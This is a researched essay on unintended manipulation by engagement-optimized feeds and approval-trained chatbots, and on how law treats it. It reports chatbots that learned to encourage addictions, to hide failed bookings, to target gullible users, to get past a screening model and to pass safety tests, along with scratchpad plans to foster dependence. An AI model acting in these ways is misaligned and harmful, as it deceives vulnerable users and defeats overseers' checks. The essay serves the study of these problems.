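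A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of the kind she already likes loses the feed 0.3 expected clicks. If seven right-wing articles raised her chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40 to 75 per cent, the feed would lose 2.1 clicks and then gain 5.25 over the next 15 recommendations. If articles did not change users, a feed that had already identified her as left-wing would have no reason to show her right-wing articles. The feed therefore exploits its influence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense.

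They also tried a cruder policy, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept to whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that safer policies can do about as well. But the cruder policy also polarizes people, if only by accident, because about a third of its random recommendations come from the side that a partisan user opposes. Some of its later clicks probably depend on that polarization.

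All three simulations assume that content changes people in ways that help the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use such an effect without anyone programming them to. Field studies are needed to determine whether real feeds affect people this way.

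### Twitter and X

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

The tweets that the ranking chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological set varied). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The chosen tweets were also more hostile towards the other political side. The effects on readers were smaller: their anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and their opinion of the other side fell by 0.17. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that a platform that wants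 people to return would favour content that makes them feel good. Readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness.

This audit measured reactions to single tweets. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed people for about seven weeks. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. About 1,200 of these users had previously used the chronological feed.

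Among those 1,200, people who switched to the algorithm used X more than those who stayed with the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the political views of people who already used it.

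Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. Those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people generally keep following such accounts after they turn the algorithm off. By the end, even the chronological feeds of those who had switched contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never had. This may be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. Another possible explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who accept the default.

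Gauthier and colleagues also cite a browser-extension experiment, published in 2025, that reordered posts in X's algorithmic feed. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down affected how people felt about the opposing party. The experiment shows that ranking can change people's feelings, but because the researchers chose the order themselves, it provides no evidence about why X's own ranking favours the posts it does.

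### Why the ranking favoured these posts

The audit and the 2026 experiment are good evidence that the algorithm influenced people, at least slightly. They leave open whether that influence helps explain the ranking. There are at least four possible reasons why a ranking would favour angry or partisan posts:

- People already enjoy arguing about politics, and the predictor has learned this.
- The posts make people angry, and anger makes them reply.
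- The posts gradually change people into heavier users, and the company has kept versions of the feed that do this.
- The platform's owner or engineers want to promote such posts.

Each of these could produce the same timeline. The last is somewhat plausible for X, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on its owner's preferences. But they also note that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes one of the largest studies of this kind, in which Twitter staff and outside academics gave about two million randomly chosen users a chronological feed. They found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

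A feed may also change people in ways that don't increase its reward. The drop in people's opinion of Zelensky was probably a side effect, since it is hard to see why it would make anyone use X more. New follows are more likely to increase the reward, because someone who follows more accounts she finds engaging has more reason to return. Usage did rise in the experiment, but this doesn't show that changes in people caused the rise, since livelier posts would raise usage even if they changed no one.

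Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving some people the algorithmic feed for several weeks and then showing everyone the same fixed selection of posts. If those who had used the algorithm engaged more with this selection, that would suggest it had changed them in a way that benefited the platform. Researchers would still need to check whether training or version selection had responded to that benefit, which outsiders can rarely do. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that, as of 2023, Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the internal settings of its models, which matter most for such a check.

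### The argument that such feeds manipulate

The case against an engagement-optimized feed that nobody designed to influence people can be set out in four premises:

1. The feed changes what its users feel, believe or do.
2. Some of these changes come about by bypassing people's reasoning or leading it astray.
3. The feed shows what it shows partly because it has this effect.
4. An influence that meets these conditions is manipulation, even if no person intended it.

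The field studies support the first premise. The second is probably true of some posts, but the studies don't show it directly. Anger can be a fitting response to a true report of an injustice, and an activist's post may contain a good argument. The third premise has the least evidence, and the philosophical accounts disagree about the fourth.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the feed |
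|---|---|---|
| Designers' purposes | A person who intends the influence | Nobody manipulates |
| Barnhill and Wood | Premises 1 and 2 | Manipulates wherever both hold |
| Pepp and colleagues | Premises 1 to 3 | Manipulates if the effect helps explain the ranking |
| Real training incentive | Premises 1 to 3, with reward in training as the explanation | Depends on which process selected the posts |
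| Behavioural intent | Different choices if the effect were certain anyway | Unknown without an experiment |
| Klenk | A function of affecting people that isn't explained by revealing reasons | Manipulates |

Suppose a feed combines a click predictor with a ranking rule and shows infuriating posts because anger gets replies. Pepp and colleagues can call this manipulation, because the posts appear partly on account of the anger they tend to cause. On a strict incentive-based account it isn't manipulation, because training rewarded only accurate predictions. If the company had instead used long-run reinforcement learning that rewarded the feed for making people angry, it would be manipulation on both accounts. Users could not tell the two feeds apart, so the strict account seems to give too much weight to how engineers divided up the software.

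An argument can avoid the third premise as it stands by starting with a more modest influence, keeping a person watching. Nobody doubts that engagement-based feeds choose videos because they have this effect. If a feed would keep people watching through compulsion as readily as through interest, it is indifferent in the way Klenk describes, and has something like the recklessness that Marcia Baron requires of a human manipulator, though without the attitude. This version needs much less evidence about anger or anxiety, but it applies just as well to a feed whose users love everything it shows them. The narrower claim, that a feed selects posts because they make people anxious, would exclude such a feed, but it is also the claim that outsiders find hardest to prove.

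### Existing tastes

Defenders of these feeds reasonably object to the third premise, arguing that a ranking reflects what people already want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes this as a common criticism of studies that use automated accounts, because a study must control for users' behaviour before it can attribute the content to the algorithm. Research on YouTube gives the objection some support. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

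The audit of Twitter was designed to test this reply. Both sets of tweets at least partly reflected the user's own choice of whom to follow, so that choice alone can't account for the extra anger. The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in each set. People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. The algorithm therefore serves people's tastes if those are defined by time spent, but it serves their stated preferences about political tweets poorly.

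Asking people what they want doesn't produce an ideal feed either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets in each person's feed according to that person's answers, the top ten became less angry, partisan and hostile. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. On reflection, people apparently want some of the hostility in political feeds.

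The 2026 experiment raises a different problem for the reply, because the algorithm changed whom people followed. A defender could answer that it only helped people find accounts that already suited them. The effects on political views did seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure. A librarian who introduces a reader to a writer she turns out to like doesn't manipulate her. But people's current tastes may be partly a product of what the feed showed them earlier. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what others choose to post, so even a chronological feed contains some of its past effects. Comparing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one may therefore underestimate the algorithm's influence.

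The reply also proves less than it seems to, because a feed can work through a weakness the user already has. The user who finds political violence repellent but hard to look away from may always have been like this. If so, the feed need not change her preferences, and there may be no reward that comes through changing them. It still gets her to spend her evenings in a way she dislikes. The human editor imagined earlier, who exploits her fascination on purpose, would still be to blame even though he left it unchanged.

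This is a limitation of the formal work on training incentives, much of which concerns changes in preferences. A causal diagram can also include her watching. But a helpful feed has the same incentive to control that, so something else must distinguish the two feeds, such as whether the feed relies on what she values or on what she can't resist. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues has the same limitation. Items that suited users' initial preferences scored well, and the model did not represent preferences that users would rather not have.

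### When the company finds out

Nobody planned the influence in the cases so far, but companies study their own products closely. Suppose a company learns that its feed's ranking makes people angrier, and it keeps the objective as it is. The company then knows about the influence, even though it didn't plan it.

On Baron's account, the company's knowledge matters a great deal. The company already aimed to keep people watching, but it was at most careless while it had no idea how the feed did so. Now it is clearly reckless because it continues in full knowledge of the risk. Noggle's account is harder to satisfy because it requires an intention to lead people astray, and knowing that this will happen isn't enough. An executive who regrets the anger and hopes that users will ignore it doesn't have that intention.

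Whether the company intends the anger or merely accepts it depends on the same fact that the field studies have not settled. Suppose its internal tests resembled the 2022 simulation, with a score of 7.49 for the long-run recommender and 5.71 for the one that maximised immediate engagement. The company keeps the long-run version for the extra 1.78, which exists largely because the recommender has changed users in ways that make them easier to engage. If users were going to change in those ways anyway, the company would have much less reason to prefer this version. By the test that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed for people, the company then intends the change in users as a means to engagement.

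Now suppose the anger doesn't increase usage and merely accompanies posts that people would have read anyway. The company would make the same choice if the anger were certain, so it doesn't intend the anger as a means. It may still intend it obliquely, because it knows that a feed with millions of users is virtually certain to make some of them angrier, even if the average effect is small and nobody can predict who they will be. The legal weight of such knowledge is also at issue in lawsuits over addictive design.

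To learn which of these descriptions fits it, a company could test a version that demotes infuriating posts and see whether usage falls. It could also ask its users. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, have the feed take the answer into account, and ask them afterwards whether they approved of any changes in themselves. They added that platforms have a conflict of interest, since some users would ask to spend less time. Approval after the fact is also weak evidence, because someone whom a feed has changed may sincerely approve of the change, as Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 with the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

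## Chatbots trained on user approval

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Developers can collect the clicks for free and use them as a reward in training. They have mostly relied on paid annotators instead, but interest in using the clicks has grown. A click records whether the user liked the reply, and users may like replies that are false or bad for them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from this kind of reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training, in four simulated services.

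| Service | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted by gambling, drugs, violence or the like | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
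| Advice on actions | Unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip medication | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political outlook | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The users were simulated. In most of the services, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. There were about 130,000 opening situations, so none repeated within a run.

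The original model behaved well apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so no one notices. Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large, developed similar behaviour.

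### Two users called Mateo

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues also divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed what they were tempted to do. The others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries, as Carroll (2024) explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

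Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and wife and wants to stop. Both versions have the same message and history, but the notes describe one as receptive to feedback and the other as convinced that the chatbot is infallible. The chatbot praises the first for his courage and offers to explore the causes of his anger. It tells the second that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

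Such a small share can be enough because training depends more on the number of examples than on their proportion. The researchers point out, in a post with the same title as the paper, that a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training data is about Paris. The later version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), is more cautious than the first and adds that targeting depends partly on how easily the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

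In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. In one test, both groups opened with identical messages and there were no notes, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. In another test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red and to treat people who liked blue properly.

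### Remedies

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up as much as three-quarters of the total. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. This helped in some services, but it failed in two ways.

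In the therapy setting, the screening model recognised most of the harmful conversations and was rejecting almost all of them by the end of training, but the chatbot still became harmful. According to the researchers' post, slightly indulgent replies that passed the screening got higher ratings than stricter ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from this difference to harmful replies.

In the booking scenario, the researchers had told the screening model that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The chatbot stopped inventing bookings and began to discourage people from making them. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival, it suggested that watching so many subtitled films might be tiring and that he could try a trailer first. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one tactic leaves the incentive in place. One would expect the same pattern from a feed that earns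 more when people feel insecure. But the chatbot's tactic changed during training, so the change is better evidence that the training process pursues approval flexibly than that the finished chatbot does.

Common safety tests mostly missed the problem. The table gives the chatbot's scores on two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

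| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot trained with safety data scored much better in tests than the original model, although it still encouraged users' addictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such tests less reliable. The therapy chatbot didn't need that ability to pass, because the test questions contained nothing to suggest a gullible user.

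### What the reward depended on

The selective targeting is strong evidence that the chatbot's behavior was not accidental. If it had encouraged people at random, it would have treated the two Mateos alike. Instead, it treated them differently in a way that matches what training rewarded. On accounts that tie intent to training, this is most of what is needed to ascribe intent.

It is less clear *what* the chatbot intended. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply and a rating, so the reward depended only on whether the pharmacist liked the answer, not on whether she went on to steal the medicine. Training therefore gave the chatbot an incentive to please her but not to make her steal. The theft would be a side effect, like poor sleep among a feed's users. For a similar reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and avoid an older term, "feedback tampering",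 which they think suggests deeper and more lasting changes in people.

The other services fit the accounts better. In booking, a reply earns a good rating by making the user believe she has a table. In advice on actions, the reply can lead the user to skip his medication, which feels good, so he rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The reward in this second case depends on what the user does, so training can reward the chatbot for getting him to do it. The best evidence of targeting therefore comes from the service where the reward depended least on changing what the user believes or does. The researchers did not test for targeting in the services where the reward depended most on such changes.

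It is also unclear whether the trained chatbot pursues approval at all. In one test, the notes about a user said that he had always opposed drugs but depended heavily on the chatbot's guidance, and that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. When he asked whether he should take it, the chatbot said yes in 19 of 20 attempts. Gameable users in training had wanted support for something they were already tempted to do, but this man wasn't tempted and had no obvious reason to like the answer. The chatbot may have acquired a habit of encouraging anyone whose notes mention dependence, much as the game-playing system acquired one of running to the right. To test for behavioural intent, researchers could tell the chatbot that the user was certain to approve of whatever it said, and see whether the encouragement stopped.

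### The chatbot's written reasons

Williams and colleagues also had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, in a "scratchpad" hidden from the user. If a model plans to exploit people, the plan might appear there. They had not used a scratchpad in training, so no reward had shaped the reasoning directly.

The chatbot's reasoning occasionally contained something like a plan. In one case, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through his shifts, and the chatbot writes that it has to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". In another, a woman wants a handbag that costs more than her rent, and the chatbot's stated aim is to make her dependent on its opinions. Far more often, the reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In the case of the thousands of doctors, the chatbot concluded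 in one scratchpad that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after people's habit of finding reasons for what they were going to do anyway.

Incentive-based intent and stated plans therefore do not always match. Most of the time, the chatbot did what training had rewarded without stating any intention to exploit the user. When it did state one, the aim was often something that training had not rewarded. In the therapy service, for example, the chatbot got no extra reward if people came back or became dependent, because each conversation ended after one reply. These statements may reflect stories about manipulative therapists more than the cause of the behaviour.

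The instructions may have contributed too. Early scratchpads were vague, so the researchers used what they describe as a very extreme prompt, which told the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. A person pressed in this way might well invent a motive. Writing in a scratchpad can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the booking service, the chatbot usually invented a successful booking when it replied directly, but with a scratchpad it stopped inventing details and just did not mention the error. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent from the scratchpads, because earlier research shows that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

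The chatbot's justifications are a problem for accounts that define manipulation by the influencer's attitude. Taken at face value, the justifications describe a therapist who sincerely believes that the drug will help. On Noggle's 1996 account, a sincere adviser is not manipulating anyone, however bad the advice. An account based on incentives ignores what the chatbot writes about itself. This seems an advantage here, since training can apparently produce both the behaviour and a flattering explanation of it.

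### GPT-4o in April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

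OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

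OpenAI's judgement is useful evidence because the company could inspect the training, but it concerns only one factor among several. OpenAI did not describe a version retrained without the new reward, which a comparison like Kasirzadeh and Evans's would require.

User approval served as a reward during training, and it also influenced the decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. An analysis of the training reward alone would have missed this effect of approval on the release.

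No one at OpenAI seems to have wanted this behaviour, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. On an account based on designers' purposes, there would therefore be no manipulator. On an incentive-based account, the model can count as intending to please, for the same reason as in the therapy service. Whether it also aimed to make people angry or impulsive depends on whether those changes led to more approval, which is unclear from the company's explanation.

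In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for empty flattery, just as longer horizons reduced the reward for clickbait at YouTube. It could also reward a chatbot for changing users so that they are easily satisfied or would miss it.

### Companion apps

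Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so a user's attachment is part of the product. Williams and colleagues noticed that, as of 2024, the two best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something terrible had occurred on such apps. In one, a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the British queen. In the other, a man died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on an app from Chai Research. Both apps were among the few publicly known to train on some form of user feedback, and Chai had described training its chatbots for engagement. The researchers think the Chai chatbot's messages resemble those in their experiment and could have resulted from engagement training working against safety training.

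Two cases can't establish this. Companion apps probably attract more lonely and troubled people than other chatbots do, so such cases might be more common there regardless of what the apps were trained on. The companies' training records would be better evidence than the messages.

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. The developer may have written a clingy character into the prompt. The model may be imitating the way lovers talk in novels. Or training may have rewarded longer conversations, and sad replies may have kept people talking. The user reads the same words in each case, and if she stays up out of guilt, Barnhill could call all three manipulative. Only the third involves a training incentive to keep her there. A developer could check for such an incentive by comparing how often the chatbot gave sad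 replies before and after engagement training. The evidence would be stronger if those replies went mainly to users who tend to stay when they get them.

### A goal supplied by the prompt

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports the largest experiment on manipulation by a chatbot. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and divided them into three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the third read cards that argued for one side. In both chatbot groups, the prompt gave the chatbot a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. The prompt also told the chatbot to use particular manipulative tactics in one group and not to deceive anyone in the other.

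In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the prompt asked for such tactics, and 8.8 per cent did when it gave only the goal. The second figure is more interesting because the model chose those tactics itself, but the researchers still supplied the goal. The study therefore can't show that training gave the model an aim of its own. It also didn't test the chatbot without a goal, so it doesn't show how often such tactics appear in that case.

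Using more of these tactics did not reliably change more minds. On policy questions, both chatbots were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, with no measurable difference between the chatbots. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most common tactics, were associated with *less* change in what people believed and did. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may use guilt more with people who are already resisting. Still, if training had rewarded Gemini for changing people's minds, it would probably have dropped tactics that didn't work. Their persistence fits better with a model that reproduces bad tactics from the many human arguments in its training data.

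### Simulated users and imitation

Critics can object that the simulated users in the therapy experiment exaggerate the danger. The researchers instructed gameable users to want harmful encouragement, made the booking tool fail every time and arranged for harmful actions to turn out well. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. The DeepMind study gives the objection some independent support, since its chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

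Williams and colleagues reply that a few such users are enough. Some people plausibly reward validation, judge a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to notice what a chatbot has done out of sight. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right. In the GPT-4o update, real users' approval also seems to have made a deployed model more sycophantic. None of this shows that real feedback would produce a chatbot that recommends methamphetamine. A company would also combine that feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did. The simulations are good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a gullible minority, though they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

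The other objection is that models that flatter users are only imitating the text they learn from, in which people often flatter one another. Some evidence supports this. The original Llama model already tended to agree with users about politics, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning. Their training method also relied on the chatbot happening to produce a well-rated reply, so the first encouraging replies must have come from earlier training.

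The favourite-colour test is the best answer to the objection that the chatbot was only imitating human writing. Nothing in human writing suggests that people who like red want a therapist to endorse their gambling, so the chatbot could have learned this only from the ratings. It may have learned what encouragement sounds like by imitation, but the reward explains which users it encouraged. The test also limits what one can conclude about the chatbot's aims, because the ratings taught it to respond to red. A user with a red scarf and sound judgement would presumably get the same bad advice.

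## Legal responsibility when intent is missing

Suppose a chatbot trained on user approval encourages a man to keep gambling until he loses his savings. If he sues the developer and has to prove that somebody meant him to gamble, he will probably lose, because the developer only wanted replies that people would like. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many areas of law make liability depend on intent, and that companies might escape liability in those areas by using AI.

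Legal systems can respond in at least four ways. The table applies them to the meditation app, which was rewarded for completed sessions and learned to make users dependent, though its makers didn't want this.

| Approach | What the claimant must show | Is the company liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person's intent | Someone at the company meant to make users dependent | No |
| Infer intent from design and foreseeable effects | The company chose the reward and could foresee the result | Yes, if dependence was foreseeable enough |
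| Judge by effect | The app made users dependent, and this harmed them | Yes |
| Attribute intent to the app for limited purposes | The app reliably acted to make users dependent | Yes, if the company has to answer for the app |

The first approach protects people from punishment for accidents, which is why criminal law relies on it most. The second is much older than AI. American tort law, for example, treats someone who knew a result was substantially certain as if they had wanted it, and criminal law similarly recognises oblique intent. The fourth also has precedents, since courts already convict corporations by attributing employees' knowledge and intent to the corporation.

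### Market manipulation

Financial law shows how much the choice of approach can matter. A trading program rewarded for profit might learn to place large buy orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them. When other traders mistake the orders for real demand, the price rises and the program sells. Regulators call this *spoofing*.

In the United States, the ban on spoofing in futures markets covers only people who place an order intending to cancel it before the trade goes through. For securities, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a claim under the main anti-fraud provision requires *scienter*, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, although many lower courts also accept recklessness. When a person commissions trading software, its design can help prove their intent. At the trial of Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the spoofing ban, his programmer testified that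 Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. If a program discovers spoofing by trial and error, prosecutors have no such request to use as evidence.

The United Kingdom's Market Abuse Regulation does not require intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulator can therefore fine a firm for what its program did without showing that anyone planned it. The criminal offence of creating a misleading impression does require intent.

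Honest traders often cancel orders, so a rule based on effects needs a way to excuse them. Incentive-based intent could help. A firm could check whether training had rewarded the program for profits that came from misleading other traders. It could also run the program in a simulated market where the price was certain to rise anyway, and see whether it still placed the orders. But under American law, proving that the program intended to mislead would not be enough, because a court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to a person or a firm.

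In December 2023, US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a different solution in a bill that Congress did not pass. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the scienter requirement and made people strictly liable for violating securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act combines intent and effect in a single provision. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits putting an AI system on the market, or using one, if it meets three conditions:

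- It deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, in that they make it appreciably harder for them to decide in an informed way, and so lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm to someone, or such harm is reasonably likely.

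The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have a purpose, while "or the effect" suggests that nobody needs one. The European Commission tried to resolve this in guidelines published in February 2025, which interpret purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so. A provider's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary, and the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to". The objective can even be one of the system's own implicit objectives.

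The Commission gives two examples of how a system might learn such techniques. The system's training data may contain many instances of manipulation (here the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues), or the system may learn to game human feedback. The first example resembles the chatbot on the photo service's cancellation page, and the second the therapy chatbot that encouraged gamblers. The ban therefore covers more than accounts of intent that require a real training incentive, because those accounts exclude the first case.

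An exception covers manipulation that is "merely incidental". To apply it, an authority has to distinguish incidental from systematic manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues wanted their notion of intent to make this distinction. In 2023, Franklin and colleagues suggested that regulators look for systems that earn reward by covertly influencing people. Training records could then help show that a pattern was not incidental.

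However, the Commission allows the exception only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Whether a technique counts as "purposeful" thus depends partly on how careful the provider was, which has little to do with purpose in the ordinary sense. In one of the Commission's own examples, a well-being chatbot meant to keep people healthy exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban is close to a rule against negligence in practice, because it applies regardless of intent if the provider could reasonably expect serious harm, such as a heart attack, and did nothing to prevent it.

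The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the influence discussed so far. The average rise in anger that Milli and colleagues measured among Twitter users would probably not qualify. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will protect people who use chatbots for therapy, because the damage may build up over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines do recognise harm that accumulates, so the difficulty may lie more in proving it. Franklin and colleagues had asked legislators to cover changes in preferences as well as behaviour, since a change in preferences may not affect what someone does until much later, but the final text refers only to behaviour.

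The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that violate it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators simplified parts of the Act in 2026 but kept this prohibition. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists it first among nine banned practices. The ninth ban, on AI-generated sexual imagery of people who have not consented, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly.

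### Addictive design in court

American courts have dealt with similar questions in product design lawsuits. In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. The trial concerned whether such platforms deliberately addict and harm children. According to the Associated Press report *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

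A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July 2026, and YouTube, which Google owns, appealed a few days later.

The jury's finding about Meta closely resembles Marcia Baron's account of manipulation. It attributes to the company both an aim, to hook young users, and indifference to what this does to them. A jury can reach such a conclusion without deciding whether training rewarded a feed for making anyone anxious. But the aim alone would prove little, since most television producers also want people to keep watching. Showing indifference requires further evidence, such as what a company knew about the harm and how it responded.

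Courts have also let claims about chatbots proceed on the basis of design. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a companion chatbot and took his own life. His mother argued that the company had released a product that was foreseeably dangerous to vulnerable users and lacked adequate safeguards. She did not allege that the chatbot meant to hurt him. The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for creative expression and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), cite this as evidence that courts can deal with such harm without deciding whether a chatbot is conscious. They also warn against reading too much into the ruling, which let the claims go forward without deciding whether they were true.

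### Risky agents without intentions

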